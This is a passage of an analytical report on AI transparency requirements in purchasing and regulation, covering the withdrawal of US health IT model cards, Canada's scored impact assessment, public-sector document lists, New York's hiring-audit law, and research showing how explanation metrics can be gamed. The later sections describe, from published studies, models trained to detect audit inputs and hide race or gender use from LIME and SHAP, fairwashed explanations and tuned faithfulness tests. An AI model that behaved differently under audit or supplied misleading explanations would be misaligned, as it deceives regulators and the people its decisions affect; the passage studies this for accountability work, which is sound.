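
The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. This is milder overall than the proposal, but the rule still drops the cards and the risk-management duty, as ONC had planned. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026.

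Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health care AI, lists the agency's final reasons for the withdrawal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling."

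Gayed (2026) gives another reason in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that approves of the change and also promotes shares in Oracle, which makes record software. According to the newsletter, ONC found too little benefit to justify the cost and noted that fairly few developers had to comply. The small number of developers is hard to reconcile with the complaint about discouraged investment. If few developers had to fill in cards, the total burden can't have been very large, although it may have been heavy for those few. A few developers can also serve many hospitals, so the number of companies affected is a poor guide to how many buyers lose the information.

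The division of labour with other regulators also has a gap. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. That leaves only the rule against discrimination to cover them. A hospital trying to obey that rule would want to know whether a tool uses race, and vendors had to disclose that on the card.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings from HTI-5 with a net present value of $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year from 2027 in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. The two figures are equivalent, because $108.1 million ÷ 0.07 is about $1.54 billion. The estimate covers all 21 removed or revised criteria, and the model cards were one part of one of them. The $1.55 billion is therefore far too high as an estimate of the cost of AI transparency, though it is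 impossible to tell from the total by how much.

Pennic also describes these as savings for software developers. A figure for developers' savings doesn't include what a hospital spends if its lawyers now have to negotiate for the same information in each contract. That cost may well be small for a large hospital that already sends vendors long questionnaires.

### Objections and an uneven answer

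*Nonalgorithmic* reports that a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed removing them. Hospital, informatics and state officials argued for keeping disclosure, while some radiologists found the list too prescriptive. The comments aren't a representative sample, since people who stand to lose something are more likely to write in, but they do weaken any suggestion that buyers considered the cards useless.

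The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record software, said it was pleased with several of the changes and with some of ONC's decisions not to go ahead with its original proposals. Its statement on the day the rule was released doesn't mention model cards, but the association was still studying the rule, so the omission doesn't show that its members were indifferent to them.

ONC had also proposed removing all 13 criteria on privacy and security, but it kept them after most of the people who commented on that plan opposed it. Gayed recounts that health care providers warned they would have to check each product for the protections themselves, and that developers might drop the protections to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to get such features written into a contract.

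That is very close to Craige's case for the model cards, which ONC rejected. Gayed defends the difference by arguing that security is hard for buyers to verify, whereas how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice that ONC can leave to the market and other regulators. The reverse seems true for at least some of the 31 items. A hospital can test whether a program locks itself after ten minutes of inactivity, but it can't find out who was in the training data unless the vendor tells it.

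Gayed's distinction works better for performance. A hospital with enough patients and a good analyst can run a sepsis alert silently for a few months and count the cases it misses. The hospital would learn more from this about how the alert performs on its own patients than from any figure on a card. A small rural hospital is unlikely to have the analyst, and it may see too few sepsis cases in that time for the count to be reliable.

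### Who was supposed to read the cards

Nonalgorithmic accepts the claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards but gives no rate, and without one the claim remains an assertion. It is plausible, because someone with a minute to respond to an alert won't spend it reading about the demographics of a training set. Vendors could easily have produced figures, since software can log each time a user opens a screen.

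Even a measured rate of card openings would be hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital has 20 predictive tools that together raise 200,000 alerts a year. A six-person safety committee reads every card before the tool goes live and again twelve months later, which comes to 240 openings. If nobody else opens a card, the openings equal about 0.12% of alerts. An agency would call that a failure if it expected clinicians to consult the cards, but if it expected committees to do so, it would find that every intended reader had read every card twice.

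The dispute is about who was meant to read the list. Some commenters on the proposal told ONC that the real readers were the hospital staff responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. The text of the rule suggests that these readers were intended from the start, rather than thought up by the list's defenders after clinicians didn't read it. HTI-1 required the software to let "a limited set of identified users" see the attributes, and ONC's guide explains that the hospital would identify those users and that the software didn't have to offer the function to everybody. A hospital could have restricted the cards to its safety committee and complied fully.

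ONC's guide prescribed no particular format for the attributes and told developers to work one out with their customers. Some reports describe the requirement differently. Pennic writes that developers had to display the attributes to clinicians at the point of care, and Gayed describes a clinician-facing screen that nobody read. If vendors built screens for the bedside, they chose one of several ways to comply, and low use of those screens is at least partly evidence about where the vendors put them.

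But the argument about purchasing staff also has a weakness. HTI-1 guaranteed access to users of the software, and a hospital comparing two record systems before buying isn't yet a user of either. The hospital could ask both vendors for their cards, and a vendor that had already written them would have had little excuse to refuse, but the rule didn't require the vendor to answer. The public was entitled to a summary of each developer's risk management, which could leave out the model's code and how the developer had chosen individual inputs.

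The rule was much better suited to decisions about which available tools to switch on. Hospitals make these decisions regularly, though they seldom replace their record systems, and HTI-1 required the software to let selected staff make them. Those staff could read the card for a new sepsis alert before any nurse saw the alert. Nonalgorithmic describes this use and a second one, in which the hospital could later compare what the tool did with what the vendor had promised on the card.

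The evidence that committees used the cards in this way is as thin as the evidence for clinicians. The handbook *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* treats the 31 attributes as a required item when a hospital considers a new tool, and reports that the rule led several major academic centres to adopt the model card format. That makes the claim about committees credible for large teaching hospitals. But the handbook doesn't count how many hospitals follow its recommendation, or give a case in which a card led one to reject a tool. Supporters of the list therefore rely on assertions about its readers, as ONC does, though they have the better reading of the rule.

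### One settled year

The duty will have lasted a few days less than two years when it ends. From December 2025, every vendor knew that ONC wanted to abolish the cards, so a company that tracked down a missing validation study in 2026 would have been spending money on a requirement that would probably soon disappear. Poor cards from that year would therefore show little about how vendors respond to a rule they expect to last. Hospitals had the same reason not to build their purchasing around the list, and many were presumably still bound by contracts they had signed before it existed.

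The case also can't show whether requiring disclosure produces more of it than recommending disclosure. Mehta and colleagues could score disclosure by device makers because the FDA puts the summaries online. Vendors kept model cards inside their products, where customers could see them but outside researchers generally could not. This may serve customers well, but it makes it very hard for anyone else to find out whether vendors gave careful answers, boilerplate or "Unknown".

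The rule's design does support a narrower conclusion about count requirements, which is that this one would have been easy to satisfy on paper and easy to game. ONC chose the topics but left almost everything else open, including the measures, the format, how hard a vendor had to search before entering "Unknown", and whether the entries were true. A vendor could have completed all 31 fields without doing any new tests. This doesn't show that vendors did so, and a vendor that expects its customers to read the card carefully has reasons apart from certification to fill it in properly.

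Records from another American programme show how much more an outside check can reveal. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to documents that Nonalgorithmic describes, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Nonalgorithmic also notes that the companies are paid partly from the savings on denials. It gives the 31-item list too much credit, though, in saying that the model cards existed to bring out facts of this kind. The list asked who had funded a tool's development, not how the vendor makes money from its decisions, and the reversal rate came from people who checked the decisions one by one.

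Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. Some will, which may finally allow a comparison that was impossible under the rule. Hospitals could save the cards they have now and compare them with what their vendors supply in 2027. If the cards stay much the same everywhere, the duty was either cheap to meet or unnecessary. If large hospitals keep getting full answers and small ones do not, the list had the effect Craige described, and its withdrawal will have hurt the hospitals with the least bargaining power most.

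## Scores and document lists in public-sector purchasing

Governments can get information from vendors more easily than most hospitals can, because they can write the rules for their own purchases. Canada relies on its scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, while the United States, Britain and a coalition of American local governments rely on lists of documents or facts.

### How Canada scores a system

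Canadian departments must complete the questionnaire under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, even when a company built the system. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run, issued the directive, which took effect in 2019. It covers about 97 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies even if the software only helps an official decide, for example by summarising an applicant's file.

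In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points:

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The nine algorithm questions cover, among other things, whether the system can explain how it arrives at its outputs. Together they are worth less than 9% of the total, so a department that picks a model nobody can understand adds only a few points to its score. The data questions can add more than three times as many.

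Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern what the department has done about the risks. It can earn these mitigation points for consulting people, keeping audit trails or having software that produces reasons for its decisions. If it earns at least 80% of the points, the raw score is reduced by 15%; otherwise the score doesn't change. The resulting percentage sets the impact level, which is I up to 25%, II from 26% to 50%, III from 51% to 75% and IV above that.

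Suppose a department buys software that recommends which grant applications to refuse, and the department's answers add up to 95 raw points, or 56%, which puts the system at Level III. The system stays there with 61 of the 77 possible mitigation points (79%), but a 62nd point takes it past the 80% threshold, which cuts the score by 15% to 80.75, just under 48%, and moves the system down to Level II.

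The same mitigation work may not lower a system's level elsewhere on the scale. A raw score of 65% falls to about 55%, which is still Level III. The reduction changes the level only for raw scores of roughly 26–29%, 51–59% or 76–88%. A department can therefore calculate in advance whether the last few mitigation points would lower the level, which makes the total easier to game.

### What the level changes

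The Secretariat set out the duties at each level in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision from November of that year. The directive has since been renumbered, so details may differ, but these were the main differences between levels:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Publish how the system works in general | Also give reasons to each person refused or facing regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
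| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Staff training | General | General | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Senior official in charge of the programme | Senior official in charge of the programme | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also says the directive requires a human to make the final decision at the top two levels.

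The grant software that dropped from Level III to Level II therefore no longer needs the department head's approval or a human to make the final decision, but refused applicants must still receive the same explanation.

The score changes the required explanation only at the bottom of the scale. A simpler system with 48 raw points, or 28%, is at Level II. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and the system drops to Level I. Under the draft, a refused applicant would then get a general description of the system on a website, and the department would no longer have to give them individual reasons unless another law required it. The department may have earned some of its mitigation points by buying software that can generate reasons.

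When individual reasons are required, they must describe the principal factors behind the system's output and how officials used it. The draft gives a decision tree, scoring or the weights of certain factors as examples. This improves on the earlier wording, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had criticised for leaving unclear what counts as a "meaningful explanation". The draft still doesn't specify how many factors to give or how to identify them. A Canadian department using a learned model has no approved formula for choosing reasons, whereas American lenders have two for scorecards.

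### Who checks the answers

Departments score themselves. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversee the process, acknowledged in an interview for *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) that the assessments vary in quality. He suggested that they are stronger when a department consults his team, which it doesn't have to do. The Secretariat tells departments to be ready to supply documentary evidence on request. Most of the answers are also very short. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) finds that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the assessment of a system that sorts visa applications call for a written explanation.

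A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score, which could matter a great deal when the system comes from a vendor. If the vendor won't disclose whether its algorithm keeps learning after installation, the instruction, taken literally, makes the department pick the answer that adds the least risk, so the vendor's secrecy lowers the raw score. On a mitigation question, the department loses points for not knowing, as one would expect. Readers of an American hospital's model card could at least see from an "Unknown" entry that something was missing, but in the Canadian total an unknown answer looks the same as a safe one.

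Outside review catches some scoring mistakes. From Level II upwards, a department must consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a summary. Under the 2024 draft, the expert would also review the questionnaire and its supporting documents, as well as the system. Level I systems need no such review, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I doesn't have to consult an expert who might notice the mistake.

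The draft also proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. This would identify who vouched for the system's compliance, but a summary written by the department isn't an independent check either.

*CIMM* (2023), a briefing note from the immigration department, IRCC, to a parliamentary committee, reports that no one had found the department in breach of the directive. IRCC had also received a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the government's latest review of how departments are managed. It had published more assessments than any other department, so the score may well be deserved. But the score measures compliance with the process, and a department could earn it with explanations that applicants found useless.

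If departments were gaming the questionnaire, mitigation scores might bunch just above 80%, or final scores just below the boundaries between levels. No one seems to have published a study looking for this. Kaye counted only 22 published assessments in August 2024, too few for such a pattern to be convincing.

The Secretariat has also changed the questions and points several times, so raw totals from different years aren't comparable. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give 30 raw points and Level I to a system that helps manage the recalculation of employment insurance claims. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another system that prioritises such recalculations show 27 points but Level II, presumably because that assessment used a version with a lower maximum.

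Neither insurance system got the 15% reduction, and neither did an immigration system whose assessment, IRCC (2023), shows 52 raw points and 35 mitigation points. An earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 raw points and 46 mitigation points. If the department used that version, it earned 76% of the mitigation points and missed the threshold by two points. The reduction would have left the system at Level II anyway, so the department had no reason to find two more. Three assessments prove little, but a department determined to game the score would probably have tried harder.

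### What the published assessments reveal

A complete assessment can still leave out what an applicant most wants to know. IRCC's document states that the tool's rules may be withheld from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system. The concern is reasonable, since people who knew the rules could tailor their applications to them. But the directive's duty to explain a refusal favors disclosure, and a points total can't be used to decide how much the department should reveal.

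Kaye describes how Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, found that IRCC had published an analysis by gender and age along with its assessment of a system for sorting work permit applications from young people. Tao and other lawyers had asked for such analyses before with little success. From this one they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants, none of which could be worked out from the assessment's score.

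Canada introduced a public register of its AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. The entries record what each system does, who built it and what data it uses. They mostly leave out how much discretion officials keep, what training they get and how uncertain the outputs are. Someone contesting a decision would need those details, because a score affects the decision much more if officials always follow it than if they may ignore it. Das and colleagues studied the register's wording and did not test the systems, so they can't say whether the departments lacked this information or just didn't enter it.

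About 86% of the 409 registered systems are for internal use, and many of those need no assessment because they don't affect anyone's rights or benefits. Subtracting the 22 assessments from 409 therefore wouldn't give the number of violations. The register doesn't make it easy to tell which internal systems do affect rights or benefits.

The directive also has several exemptions. The Secretariat's scope guide exempts systems that predate April 2020 unless the department significantly modifies them, and retraining a model doesn't count as a modification if the system still works in much the same way. The tax agency is exempt because of its own founding law. Software that only applies criteria spelled out in legislation, such as a minimum age of 18, is exempt too. A department that sorts applications by age and province under a statutory rule therefore needs no assessment, but it would need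 one if it used criteria learned by a machine. The exemption for statutory criteria gives departments a mild incentive to use rules that people can follow.

Much of Canada's record concerns a department assessing its own work, so it provides less evidence about vendors than its prominence suggests. IRCC produced nearly half of the assessments Kaye counted, but in December 2023 it said it had no contracts with companies for AI or automated decision services covered by the directive.

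The strongest provision for purchased systems doesn't involve the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, requires a department that buys proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for a particular audit, investigation or court case. The department may also bring in outsiders to do this work. An investigator with that right could test whether the reasons a vendor supplies match the model. It is unclear how often departments have used the right.

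### The American document list

US federal agencies that buy language models have a list of documents instead of a score. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the list in December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which carries out an executive order under which agencies should buy only truthful and ideologically neutral models. The documents are meant mainly to help agencies judge those two qualities, and only incidentally to help anyone understand a decision.

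Agencies must obtain at least four things from the vendor:

- a policy on acceptable and unacceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card that covers training, risks and scores on benchmarks (standard tests);
- resources that help staff use the product;
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

Agencies can ask for more detail about training and testing when a purchase calls for it. OMB advises them against demanding model weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network.

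Large developers already published use policies and model cards before the memo, so for them the minimum list mostly turns existing practices into contract terms. A smaller company may have more work to do if it builds a product on someone else's model and has never written a card for that product. OMB set no minimum benchmark score and let vendors choose the benchmarks, so two agencies could receive complete cards that can't be compared, much like the two sepsis alerts whose vendors reported different measures.

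The four items are transparency disclosures. If a model drops a crucial fact from a summary of a benefit claim, an official can report the mistake through the feedback route but won't find its cause in the card. Some proposals go further than the memo and would have federal buyers favour interpretable AI.

The advice about weights is sensible for most purchases, because weights are valuable trade secrets and a purchasing officer couldn't use them. But researchers need access to a model's internals to study its computations, so an agency that follows the advice will have to either trust the vendor's claims about those internals or negotiate supervised access. Canada's right to test may be a compromise, because testing can be done on the vendor's premises without handing over a copy of the model.

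Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month the General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared contracts, circulated a draft clause that would add the memo's principles to its agreements with AI vendors. These steps show that officials were putting the memo into effect, but not what vendors handed over or whether anyone rejected a product because of its card.

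### Public records and a shared form

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a template that public bodies fill in for publication. Each record has a short description for the public and a longer part about the tool's owner, role in decisions, data and risks. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. As in Canada, the public body is responsible for the record, so it needs the vendor's cooperation if it bought the tool.

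The standard was voluntary at first. In February 2024 the government said central departments would have to use it, but that November the *Guardian* reported that none had registered a system since. *Use of AI in Government* (House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2025) reports that there were 33 records on the website in January 2025. More have followed. The requirement probably helped, although journalists and MPs were also putting pressure on the government at the time.

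A count of records is hard to judge because nobody knows how many there should be. Thirty-three records would be good coverage if the government had 35 relevant tools and poor coverage if it had 500.

American local governments have fewer staff to draft such requirements, so some share the work. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023, offers an AI FactSheet that any public agency can attach to a purchase. The vendor fills in the product's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and performance, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. The form also has a space for how the outputs can be explained, an item that is not on OMB's minimum list.

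A common form could save vendors from answering a different questionnaire for each buyer. It also lets a small town use questions that a larger city has already thought through. But the coalition has no power over vendors. A fact sheet binds a company only if the buyer makes it part of the contract. The vendor can also answer the question about explanations with one vague sentence unless the buyer rejects it.

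### Whether buyers can use what they get

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities. They found that established purchasing rules let cities acquire a good deal of AI without a formal competition, for example through low-cost purchases, free trials or new features in software they already had. A fact sheet attached to a city's tenders would never reach the vendors of these systems. The sample is small, and the cities were interested enough in the subject to take part, so other cities may well do worse.

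Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2023, and 70% of those that replied called a lack of skills a barrier to adopting AI. The question was about using AI rather than reading vendors' documents, but an organisation that can't find people to run a model is unlikely to have staff available to question the vendor's validation study.

Vendors also withhold information, and buyers often don't ask for it. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) filed 42 public records requests in 23 American states about six kinds of predictive program, and learned little about how most of them worked. Some contractors claimed trade secrecy, but in many cases the government had never created or asked for the records. A document list would help much more with missing records than with trade secrecy, because it prompts an official to ask for them before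 signing, when the vendor still wants the sale.

A dispute in Houston shows what can happen when a public buyer doesn't require scores to be explainable. The city's school district bought scores from the software company SAS that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, and used them to help decide whose contracts to end. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores and the district couldn't recalculate them. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

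To fix this, the district would have needed a contract that gave teachers, or an expert acting for them, enough of the data and method to reproduce a score. A form alone would not have been enough. Reproducing a score is a much more demanding test than any in these document lists, and a vendor can't pass it with well-written prose.

### Avoidance under New York's hiring law

The best-documented case of avoidance comes from outside public purchasing. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits, not explanations. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the employer decides whether it does.

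For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some had no such tool, and others may have decided that their recruiters kept enough discretion to put the tool outside the definition. Employers needn't publish that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether one that posts nothing is following the law or ignoring it. An embarrassing audit result also gives an employer a reason to decide that its recruiters have enough discretion.

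The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential instances among the same companies. The city mostly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. Candidates can't easily complain about a tool that the employer has decided it doesn't have to mention.

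## Whether explanation metrics can be gamed and whether vendors game them

A New York employer can avoid the hiring law by deciding that its recruiters keep enough discretion. A vendor that can't avoid a rule may still be able to game it. Researchers have shown many ways to game explanation metrics in the laboratory, and some existing rules give vendors a motive to mislead, but there is hardly any documented evidence of a vendor doing so. An experiment in which a researcher plays a dishonest bank shows what a bank could do, but it doesn't measure how many banks do it.

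### What the metrics measure

Most tests of faithfulness work by deletion. If an explanation has picked out the inputs that mattered most, removing them should change the output a lot:

deletion score = (original output − output without the named inputs) ÷ original output

A model can't run with a gap in its data, so the tester has to replace the removed value. For example, a model that computes f = 2a + b outputs 5 when a = 1 and b = 3. Across the population, a averages 0 and b averages 2.5.

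| Input removed | Output with zero in its place | Fall | Output with the average in its place | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 40% | 3 | 40% |
| b | 2 | 60% | 4.5 | 10% |

Suppose a rule says that removing the top-ranked input must cut the output by at least 40%. An explanation that ranks b first passes only if the tester replaces inputs with zeros rather than averages. An explanation that ranks a first barely passes either way. Both columns are correct, because a value of 3 is large compared with zero but ordinary compared with the population, and the formula doesn't specify which comparison matters. Lenders also have to choose a baseline when they compute reasons, but here the choice affects the test as well. A vendor that may choose the replacement value after seeing both columns can make either explanation pass.

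The tester also has to decide what to remove. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare two common versions:

comprehensiveness = f(all inputs) − f(all inputs except the named ones); higher is better

sufficiency = f(all inputs) − f(only the named inputs); lower is better

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy or a low income, and an applicant has both. The explanation for the refusal cites only the bankruptcy. Removing the bankruptcy doesn't change the decision, because the low income still leads to a refusal, so the explanation scores zero for comprehensiveness, a failing score. Keeping only the bankruptcy also leads to a refusal, so the explanation scores zero for sufficiency, a perfect score.

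Another measure, infidelity, treats the explanation's weights as predictions. The tester nudges the inputs many times and checks how well the weights predict the change in output:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In the example above, weights of 2 for a and 1 for b predict every change exactly, so they score zero, the best possible score. They also rank a first, although deletion with zeros favours b.

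Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank the same pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They don't conclude that one measure is right. They argue that a faithful explanation makes a true claim about the model, but a list of inputs leaves that claim unstated. A refusal letter that lists "bankruptcy" could mean that the refusal depended on the bankruptcy, or that the bankruptcy alone would have been enough. A regulator would need to decide which claim the letter makes before choosing a metric.

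Two other properties often appear beside faithfulness. *Stability* is how little the explanation changes when the case changes slightly. A common way to measure it looks at cases close to the original and takes the worst one:

instability = largest value of (difference between the explanations ÷ difference between the cases)

*Sparsity* is how few inputs the explanation uses. Testers usually measure it by counting the inputs with nonzero weights. The advice to American lenders to give no more than four reasons has a similar aim.

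Neither stability nor sparsity is worth much by itself. A program that gave "income" as the reason for every decision would be perfectly stable and about as sparse as possible without ever consulting the model. A stability rule can also penalise faithful explanations. If a lender refuses everyone who earns under 30,000, applicants earning 29,990 and 30,010 get different decisions because of that threshold, and a faithful explanation should change between them.

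### How much a vendor can choose

A vendor can pick the explanation it prefers without falsifying anything if several respectable methods give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one explanation and against it under another.

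The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure compares the top k inputs in two explanations:

feature agreement = number of inputs on both lists ÷ k

A stricter version, rank agreement, counts an input only if it has the same position on both lists. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Disagreement was stronger on a German dataset of loan applicants with 20 inputs than on a criminal justice dataset with seven. But on photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the values from a sample, shared about 95% of their top patches.

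In a separate online study, people who work with these tools saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. This is evidence about real habits rather than gaming, but it means that a vendor that picked the most flattering explanation would look much like one that picked out of habit.

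The opportunity to game an explanation matters most when the party giving it and the party receiving it want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two cases. When a company develops a skin cancer tool with doctors, everyone wants the explanation to be useful. When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may sue, and the bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and often the reference data. On the German loan data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher", and a bank could truthfully give any of them.

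The bank can also influence explanations through its choice of model. In one experiment on medical data, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could still explain the same prediction differently for each. In another experiment, researchers trained one classifier properly, to 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels, so that it learned nothing useful. The SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart. An auditor who only checks whether an explanation looks sensible could therefore approve an explanation of a model that had learned nothing useful.

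Even a lender that groups related inputs must choose how to score the group, and few auditors would notice that choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the Shapley value of a group of inputs generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model deducts 12 points only when an applicant has a high balance on each of two cards and a low income. If the lender treats these as three separate inputs, each gets 4 points, so the cards together get 8, twice as much as income. If it treats the cards as one block, the block and income get 6 each. The lender can honestly report either that card debt was the main reason or that it tied with income.

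### Explanations that hide what a model uses

Other experiments produce misleading explanations rather than choosing among honest ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built discriminatory models and hid the discrimination from both methods. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered versions of a person's record, many of which look artificial, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise these. The model decided by race or gender alone when the detector judged a record to be real, and switched to an innocent-looking input when it judged the record to be artificial.

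| Data | Input that really decided | Innocent input ranked first by LIME | Innocent input ranked first by SHAP | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime by community | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows how much the disguise changed the model's decisions. The detector sometimes mistook real people for artificial records, so the version built to fool SHAP decided differently from the original biased model in 9% to 25% of cases. A bank might not accept that many changed decisions. The version built to fool LIME changed none. SHAP was also harder to fool when the researchers used two innocent inputs as the disguise instead of one. The success rate then fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities.

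A deletion test might not catch such a model. The test also runs the model on altered records, so the detector could recognise them and switch the model to the innocent input. This concern is reasonable, but Slack and colleagues tried the trick only on LIME and SHAP, so they didn't show that it works against deletion tests.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, left the biased model alone and produced a misleading explanation of it. Their program searches for short lists of rules that match the model's decisions while treating two groups more equally than the model does. It balances two figures:

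fidelity = share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same answer

unfairness = gap between two groups in the share who get the favourable answer

For a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.13. The researchers found rules to explain the model that showed a gap of only 0.058 and still matched it in 90.8% of cases. For a model that predicted reoffending, they cut the apparent racial gap from 0.17 to 0.080, but the rules matched the model in only 74.8% of cases. If a regulator had required 90% fidelity, only the first misleading explanation would have passed.

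Explaining one decision at a time was easier still. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighbourhood of similar cases showed some unfairness. For every one, they found rules that gave the same answer as the model but showed no unfairness. A company could give each woman an explanation that fitted her case, and the unfairness would show only if someone compared the model's decisions across the whole group.

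### Changing how the data are written down

Ordinary data preparation can have a similar effect and looks much less suspicious than a hidden detector. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a trained income model fixed and changed only how they presented age to SHAP. For one person, age was the most important input when they used exact ages, with a weight of 0.99. Sorting ages into 12 bands of equal width reduced that weight to 0.37 and moved age to fifth place.

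A program then searched for the age bands that made age look least important. The explanations still pointed to the model's actual decision in at least 88% of cases, so checking that figure would have revealed little. Race was easier to hide. In data on public health insurance, merging white and black people into one category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero, and at least 98% of explanations still pointed to the right decision. Intent is very hard to prove because an analyst can have innocent reasons for merging categories, such as having few people in some of them.

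*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) gives a reason not to exaggerate this effect. Patel also grouped ages into bands before passing them to a fixed income model, but compared the resulting changes in the explanations with the variation from rerunning the same method. The SHAP weight for age moved by between 2.4 and 59 times that variation, so the effect was real. But in the typical case the three most important inputs stayed the same under every set of bands. A refusal letter listing three reasons would therefore usually not have changed, whereas a rule that set a threshold for the weight itself could have given a different result.

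The two studies are compatible because Hwang and colleagues show a striking individual case and deliberately search for bad bands, while Patel used standard bands on 120 people from one dataset. Careless banding probably does little harm to a short list of reasons, but a vendor that searches for bad bands can do a good deal of harm.

### Tuning the test

A vendor can also adjust the measurement without changing the model or the explanation. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) examines this for deletion tests on images. The tester removes pixels in batches, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and plots how quickly the model's output falls. The smaller the area under the curve, the more faithful the explanation is judged to be. The researchers varied the batch size, what replaced the pixels, and whether they rescaled the explanation's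 weights first. Published studies had used all these options, which made 18 combinations for each set of images.

On handwritten digits, one explanation method scored 25.20 under a standard combination and 7.86 under the most favourable one. If a rule had required a score below 10, a vendor could have passed by choosing the favourable combination, without changing the product.

Comparisons between products would be no safer. On small chest X-rays, the researchers could make any of three explanation methods come out best:

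| Settings chosen to favour | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
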